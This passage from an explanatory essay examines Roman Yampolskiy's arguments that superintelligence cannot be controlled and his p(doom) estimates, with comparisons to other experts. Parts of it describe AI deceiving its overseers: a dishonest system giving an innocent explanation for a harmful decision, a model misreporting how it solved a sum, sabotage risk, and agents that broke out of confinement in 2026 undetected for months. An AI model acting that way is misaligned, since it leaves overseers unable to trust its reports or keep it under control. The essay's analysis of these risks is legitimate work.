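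The proposal also has a practical difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy to verify easily, so they expect AI to translate what a network has learned into ordinary code. They admit that an AI able to do this for itself may already have to be an AGI, by which point it could be too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI examine the first.

### Can one AI explain another?

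For the second Docker interview, the Future of Life Institute lists a six-minute chapter on whether AI models are explainable and a five-minute chapter on using AI to explain AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy had already treated the question formally, under the name "unfairness of explainability."

The argument involves a decision-maker, an explainer and a verifier who accepts or rejects the decision. The only complete explanation is a record of the whole computation, which the verifier cannot follow. Any shorter explanation leaves several possible reasons for the system's decision. A dishonest system can therefore make harmful decisions that also have an innocent explanation. The better it understands the verifier, the more harm it can do without being caught.

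A system that explains its own decisions can choose the decision and the explanation together. Deception is harder when another AI does the explaining, because the system has to predict what that AI will say. The theorem, which is supported only by a sketch of a proof, is therefore a reason to be wary of trusting explanations and to use an independent explainer.

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have since found a clear case in which a model's explanation of its own work was wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in schools, carrying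 the 1.

The researchers could tell that this was wrong because they had looked inside the model. But they wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model was doing. That is enough to catch some false explanations, but it is far from the complete translation of a network into verifiable code that Tegmark and Omohundro need.

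### Would human-like AI be safer?

In 2024, Yampolskiy and Docker discussed for nine minutes whether people who cannot understand an alien intelligence might do better to build one that thinks like them. Yampolskiy rejects this idea in the 2020 paper on the principle of "garbage in, garbage out". He argues that people lie, steal and start wars, so an AI with human values would be as unsafe as a typical person, and much more powerful.

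Yampolskiy argues that copying a trustworthy person would not solve the problem either, because two copies would start to differ as soon as they had different experiences. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that if someone accidentally copies a self-interested AI, neither copy can perfectly control the other, because they would compete for the same scarce resources. Copying the brain in software could also leave people with a mind they do not understand. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who lists brain emulation among the methods that guarantee this lack of understanding.

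Even so, "as unsafe as a typical person" is a much milder claim than near-certain doom. Most people would not exterminate humanity even if they could. The danger comes from giving one such mind far more power than everyone else, so human-like AI would be safer if many systems of similar ability could keep one another in check. Yampolskiy would object that several AIs would be harder to control than one.

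### Will AI be aligned by default?

The interview also covered whether AI will turn out aligned without special effort. In 2020, Yampolskiy argued that safe designs are a tiny minority of all possible minds, so the chance of getting one by luck is "infinitely small". But developers train models on human writing, reward the behaviour they want and discard versions that customers dislike, rather than picking minds at random. We can't infer how likely that process is to produce a safe mind from how rare safe minds are among all possible ones.

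He argues more convincingly that friendliness is an extra constraint, so an AI without it may perform better and outcompete friendly ones. Russell points to an opposing commercial pressure, since a company whose household robot cooked the family cat would soon be out of business. That pressure works best on faults that customers can see.

Dalrymple, who led the 2024 paper on guaranteed safety, has become much more hopeful. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he puts his probability of doom at 5 per cent. He thinks cultural evolution has brought human values close to what is actually good, and that further reflection will bring them closer. If so, a wise AI might arrive at similar values. Yampolskiy's arguments about proof do not address this view, but it assumes that objective moral truth exists, as does the hope that smarter machines will be kinder.

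Current models give some grounds for optimism. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. But Anthropic was assessing its own products, and the risk could be low for reasons other than good alignment.

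The evaluation group METR independently reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report. METR (2026) later reviewed a section of the company's February 2026 risk report, on the risks from automated research and development, and expected the company to revise the public version.

Even if the risk was as low as Anthropic judged, that would not show that alignment happens by default. Models may be safe for now only because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In that case, the risk could rise as they improve, as Yampolskiy expects.

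## How does he reach near-certain doom, and how have others received it?

Yampolskiy is best known for his p(doom), the probability he gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It has appeared in print as 99.9, 99.99 and 99.999999 per cent. The first figure implies a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding such an outcome, and the last a 1 in 100 million chance.

### Who said which number

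The longest version of his estimate was circulating by April 2024, when TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* put it at the pessimistic end of a range of expert estimates. Two months later, Altchek reported in Business Insider's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out* that Yampolskiy had told Lex Fridman the chance was 99.9 per cent over the next hundred years.

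The transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dangers of Superintelligent AI* does not support this. Fridman himself gave the figure "99.99 and many more nines" in his introduction. When he asked Yampolskiy for the probability, Yampolskiy asked about the timeframe, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy then answered with an analogy and gave no figure. He said "99.9" later in the conversation, but about how close researchers could get to complete confidence that a system is safe.

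He has readily accepted the number from others. In Digital Disruption's *How Superintelligent AI Could Destroy Us All*, Geoff Nielson asked him whether 99.99 per cent was right or missing a couple of nines, and he replied, "Keep adding nines." Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* still listed him at 99.99 per cent in September 2026.

None of these figures comes from the Docker interviews. The Future of Life Institute gives no probability on its page for either episode.

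### Doom if superintelligence is built, or doom overall?

When Nate Hagens asked him on The Great Simplification in September 2026 whether he had changed his odds, Yampolskiy said the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He compared this to building a perpetual motion machine, for which anyone would give odds of zero, and said nobody should read a meaning into each nine in the percentage. The figure therefore applies only if somebody builds superintelligence.

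The overall probability of doom also depends on whether anyone builds superintelligence. If there is a 1 per cent chance that no one ever does, the overall risk from it cannot be higher than 99 per cent. To reach 99.9 per cent, Yampolskiy would have to be at least 99.9 per cent sure that no ban, war or technical obstacle will prevent it from being built.

In 2024 he sounded almost that sure. He told Fridman he did not "for a second" think that anyone would heed his message. But when Fridman asked what might prove him wrong, his first answer was a catastrophe that stopped people from making advanced microchips. A nuclear war could do that, and few people would put the chance of one in the next century below 1 in 1,000. By 2026 he was also calling the US government's ban on a few models very promising. That should lower his overall estimate of doom, though not his estimate of doom if superintelligence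 arrives. The 99.9 per cent figure is therefore much easier to defend if it assumes that superintelligence arrives, but newspapers don't usually report it that way.

### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy set out his reasoning most plainly on Digital Disruption. He argued that companies appear to be creating AGI, that superintelligence will follow quickly, and that nobody knows how to control it. Survival would therefore require a "perpetual safety machine", and he put the chance of building one close to zero.

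His dates for the first step have moved a little. In June 2024 he cited prediction markets that pointed to AGI in 2026. In April 2026 he said on Triggernometry, a podcast hosted by Konstantin Kisin and Francis Foster, that it could be a year or two away. In September he told Hagens the labs would probably reach general superintelligence in 2027. The exact year matters little to his forecast, which covers a century. He told Fridman that if people disagreed with him only about whether it would take years or decades, he could "go with that".

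Yampolskiy's argument depends mostly on the perpetual safety machine, which would have to stay safe while the AI improved, rewrote its own code and dealt with people who wanted to misuse it, no matter who had built it or what data they had used. He accepts that developers may do a good job with the next few models, but argues that they would have to get the most complex software ever written right on the first try and then keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

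The comparison with perpetual motion is overstated, however. A machine that did work forever without fuel would create energy from nothing, which physicists have excellent evidence is impossible. No comparable law requires safety to run out. People can also repair and improve a safety system while it is in use, whereas a perpetual motion machine has to run without outside help.

The last step of his argument also has a gap, because people could lose control of a superintelligence and survive. On Triggernometry, Kisin suggested to Yampolskiy that a superintelligence might look after people like beloved pets. Yampolskiy said that this could happen and was one of the better outcomes, though owners sometimes neuter their pets or put them to sleep. He had made a similar concession to Fridman, describing a future in which people are safe but live like animals in a zoo. If he gives such futures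 even a 1 per cent chance, his probability of extinction cannot be above 99 per cent, even if superintelligence is certain and nobody can control it.

Whether a comfortable zoo counts as doom depends partly on the definition. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many people concerned with the long-term future would call it an existential catastrophe if AI permanently took power from humanity, even if it made everyone much better off. By that definition, Yampolskiy's conclusion follows almost directly from his premise, but the headlines about him are about AI wiping people out.

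### What it takes to reach 99.9 per cent

If the risk of catastrophe is the same every year, at r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − (1 − r)^100. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to about 9.5 per cent over the century. Reaching 99.9 per cent requires a yearly risk of about 6.7 per cent, and reaching TechRadar's 99.999999 per cent requires nearly 17 per cent. Both are very high risks to sustain for a hundred years, and the impossibility results do not show that the real yearly risk is close to either.

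Yampolskiy would answer that a century is not long enough, since the machine has to stay safe forever. A constant risk, however small, does make failure certain eventually, but a shrinking risk does so only if the yearly risks add up without limit. If the risk is 1 per cent a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that, the chance of ever failing is only about 18 per cent.

Much depends on whether the risk would shrink, and Yampolskiy thinks it will grow. He told Fridman that ten times the computing power reliably produces a better model, while ten times the money for a safety organisation does not produce ten times the safety. He said he could name ten breakthrough papers in machine learning but would struggle to name as many in safety, where a paper typically proposes a toy solution and points out ten new problems. This argument is better than the analogy with perpetual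 motion because it describes a trend that people can check. The trend could change, however, particularly if AI speeds up safety research as well.

His argument also relies on the number of chances to fail. A system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years makes about 3 × 10^18 of them. If each decision carried an independent risk, the chance of a fatal error would have to be below about 1 in 3 × 10^20 per decision to keep the total risk under 1 per cent. But a computer's decisions are not independent. A program that handles one case correctly will handle an identical case correctly a billion times. Most errors are also not fatal. Yampolskiy told Triggernometry that one mistake "could be the last one", which is weaker than saying it would be.

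The argument also depends on several steps, which makes near-certainty harder to justify. Doom requires that people build superintelligence, fail to control it, and die or suffer something comparable as a result. To be 99.9 per cent confident of the conclusion, Yampolskiy needs about 99.97 per cent confidence in each of the three steps, given the ones before it. Someone who is 95 per cent confident in each, which is already very pessimistic, would be about 86 per cent confident of doom.

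Yampolskiy may also have made a mistake. When Nielson asked why he did not say 100 per cent, he answered that one of his proofs might not be solid. Suppose doom is certain if his argument is right and has a 50 per cent chance if it is wrong. His estimate can then reach 99.9 per cent only if the chance that he is wrong is at most 1 in 500. That is remarkable trust in new arguments, some of them only sketched. It is especially odd coming from Yampolskiy, who told Fridman that mathematicians have found errors in theorems accepted for hundreds of years.

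His reason for adding nines does not work either. He said that he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own, and that each of them logically adds another nine. But adding a nine means cutting the chance of survival to a tenth of what it was. If he starts at 99.9 per cent and meets someone with an independent reason to expect a 20 per cent chance of doom, he should move to 99.92 per cent. To justify another nine, each person would have to identify a separate 90 per cent risk. He may have meant it as a joke. He likes to express strong convictions this way, and told Fridman that the probability that we live in a simulation was "pretty close" to 100 per cent.

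### How other estimates compare

Few people who have given a number come near his. They were often answering different questions, though, so the wording matters.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Doom from AI |
| Geoffrey Irving (2026) | 50% | Doom if superintelligence is created |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI |
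| Evan Hubinger (2026) | Over 10% | Human extinction within the next decade |
| AI researchers, median (2023) | 5% | Extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years |
| Superforecasters, median (2022) | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Yann LeCun (2024) | Under 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity |

Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answered the question closest to Yampolskiy's and said 50 per cent. Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave a figure that is more alarming than it first appears because it covers only ten years. The estimate from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, is the oldest in the table and comes from a tournament that ended before the release of ChatGPT.

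In the researchers' survey, the median answer was 5 per cent but the mean was 14.4 per cent, because a minority gave much higher answers. Altchek reported the 5 per cent as the chance of extinction, although the question also covered disempowerment.

LeCun has since stopped giving a number. According to Axios, he now says that any figure is a wild guess but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him for work on neural networks, similarly told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, also objects to assigning a p(doom), so optimists are not the only ones who doubt these numbers.

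Hinton also deals with disagreement differently from Yampolskiy. In 2024 he put his own impression of the risk above 50 per cent, but lowered his estimate to between 10 and 20 per cent to take account of other experts who were less worried. Yampolskiy adds a nine to his estimate when he meets someone who is worried for a new reason, but does not seem to lower it for people who aren't worried.

### Reporters, Fridman and the forums

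Reporters in 2024 mostly repeated Yampolskiy's estimate and said little about his argument. Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* got the argument backwards, reporting that he thought a perpetual safety machine might help prevent catastrophe, when he had used it as an example of something nobody can build. The campaign group PauseAI put him at the top of its *List of p(doom) values*, above Yudkowsky and a joke entry for pulling the trigger ten times in Russian roulette. With a six-shooter whose cylinder is spun before each pull, ten pulls carry about an 84 per cent chance of death, and it would take 38 to reach 99.9 per cent.

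Fridman pressed him much harder, saying he could not see how a system that helps people write emails would turn into one that destroys civilisation without anyone noticing the intermediate stages. Yampolskiy answered that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes years later. He compared this to a person who can multiply 20-digit numbers in their head but may seem ordinary until someone thinks to ask. He imagined a training run for GPT-5, then unreleased, in which the model became superintelligent after two months and kept training for another seven.

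As Fridman expected, GPT-5 made no such leap when OpenAI later released it. But he also expected people to see trouble coming, and the agents that broke out of confinement in 2026 went undetected for months.

Fridman then argued that no company would want to build a system it could not control, because it could not make money from it. Yampolskiy replied "bragging rights", which is a weak answer. His stronger point was that a company 1 per cent better than its rivals captures more of the profits, so each has a reason to take risks that are bad for everyone.

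When Fridman doubted that AGI was close, Yampolskiy gave his best answer of the interview. He said Fridman might well be right, but if there was a 10 per cent chance that he was wrong, it was irrational to bet all of humanity on his being right. The argument does not depend on a probability of doom near 99.9 per cent, so Fridman, who said a year later that his own p(doom) was about 10 per cent, could accept it.

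Effective altruists have taken the danger seriously for years, but many of them distrust near-certainty. Holden Karnofsky, who led the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent if transformative AI arrived very soon. The criticism applies to Yampolskiy, though Karnofsky was not writing about him.

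*My p(doom) is 17.42%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how someone can accept most of Yampolskiy's case but estimate a much lower chance of doom. The author suspects that no group can permanently control another that is much smarter, faster and more powerful, even in principle, and is very pessimistic about current alignment techniques. The estimate is lower partly because researchers may find better techniques, and an aligned superintelligence could let humanity thrive. The figure is implausibly precise, but the reasoning shows the same gap in Yampolskiy's argument, between losing control and dying.

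His premise has support. Hubinger said in September 2026 that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Kisin told Yampolskiy on air that he was struggling to find counterarguments. Yampolskiy says that other professionals either find his claim too obvious to be worth publishing or expect AI to help solve the problem when the time comes. He told Hagens that there was "really" no counterargument so far, but researchers working on provable safety have offered one. He praised their work to Fridman but denied that it could be a permanent solution.

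These people were all responding to what he said on other programmes or to the wider debate, not to the Docker interviews. Their reactions are evidence about the argument, but not about how FLI's listeners received the two episodes.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Yampolskiy discussed acceptable risk with Docker in 2023 and told Fridman his own standard in 2024. He said that trillions of dollars in benefits would not justify being only 90 per cent safe, and that people would need to be "a hundred percent" safe indefinitely.

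No technology meets that standard. Yampolskiy asked Fridman whether anyone would approve the car if its inventor announced today that it would kill 100,000 Americans a year. Fridman put the real number at 30,000 to 40,000 and said that most people would still say yes after weighing the deaths against the benefits. Yampolskiy replied that they can do this because they have the data, but that with an unpredictable superintelligence, nobody knows how many deaths to weigh against the money.

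He adds that developers are running an experiment on eight billion people who have not agreed to it and could not give informed consent, because nobody can tell them what will happen. This is a strong objection to letting a few companies decide, but a weaker reason for a complete ban. People rarely consent individually to new technologies, and a ban would also impose a decision on everyone, including patients who might have benefited. Yampolskiy answers that narrow AI can provide most of those benefits, as it did for predicting how proteins fold.

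His case is more persuasive when it rests on lower estimates. With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and even 0.1 per cent amounts to 8 million. Elon Musk puts the risk at 10 or 20 per cent and told a conference in 2024 that the probable good outcome outweighs it. Someone could accept Musk's estimate and still reasonably want to stop development, so Musk's disagreement with Yampolskiy is also about what risks anyone may take on behalf of everyone else.

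Yampolskiy's proposed alternative to the gamble has become stricter, at least in how he puts it. In 2024 he told Fridman that a pause should depend on capabilities, not time. Developers could go ahead once they could explain everything about a system, predict its intermediate steps as well as its final goal, verify it, communicate with it unambiguously and control it in some form. If he was right that they could not, the pause would become a permanent ban. He had already argued that complete explanation and prediction are impossible, so his condition effectively amounted to a ban. In 2026, on The Great Simplification, he dropped the condition and called for a permanent ban.

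He has given good reasons to doubt that a ban would last. He told Fridman that training a dangerous model then took a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but that regulation would not help once a desktop computer could do it. He called much of the existing regulation "security theater", though he supported it because it would move money from computing to lawyers. By his own reasoning, a permanent ban would also be a kind of perpetual safety machine, because it would have to hold in every country as computers got cheaper, and a single successful violation could defeat it.

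Yampolskiy relies on governments' self-interest to sustain the ban. He told Triggernometry that he suspects China would hold back if the United States signalled that it was not entering an arms race, and he told Hagens that neither Donald Trump nor the Chinese Communist Party would stay in charge after creating something more capable than all of humanity. That gives every government a reason to keep the ban, as long as it accepts his claim that nobody can control such a system.
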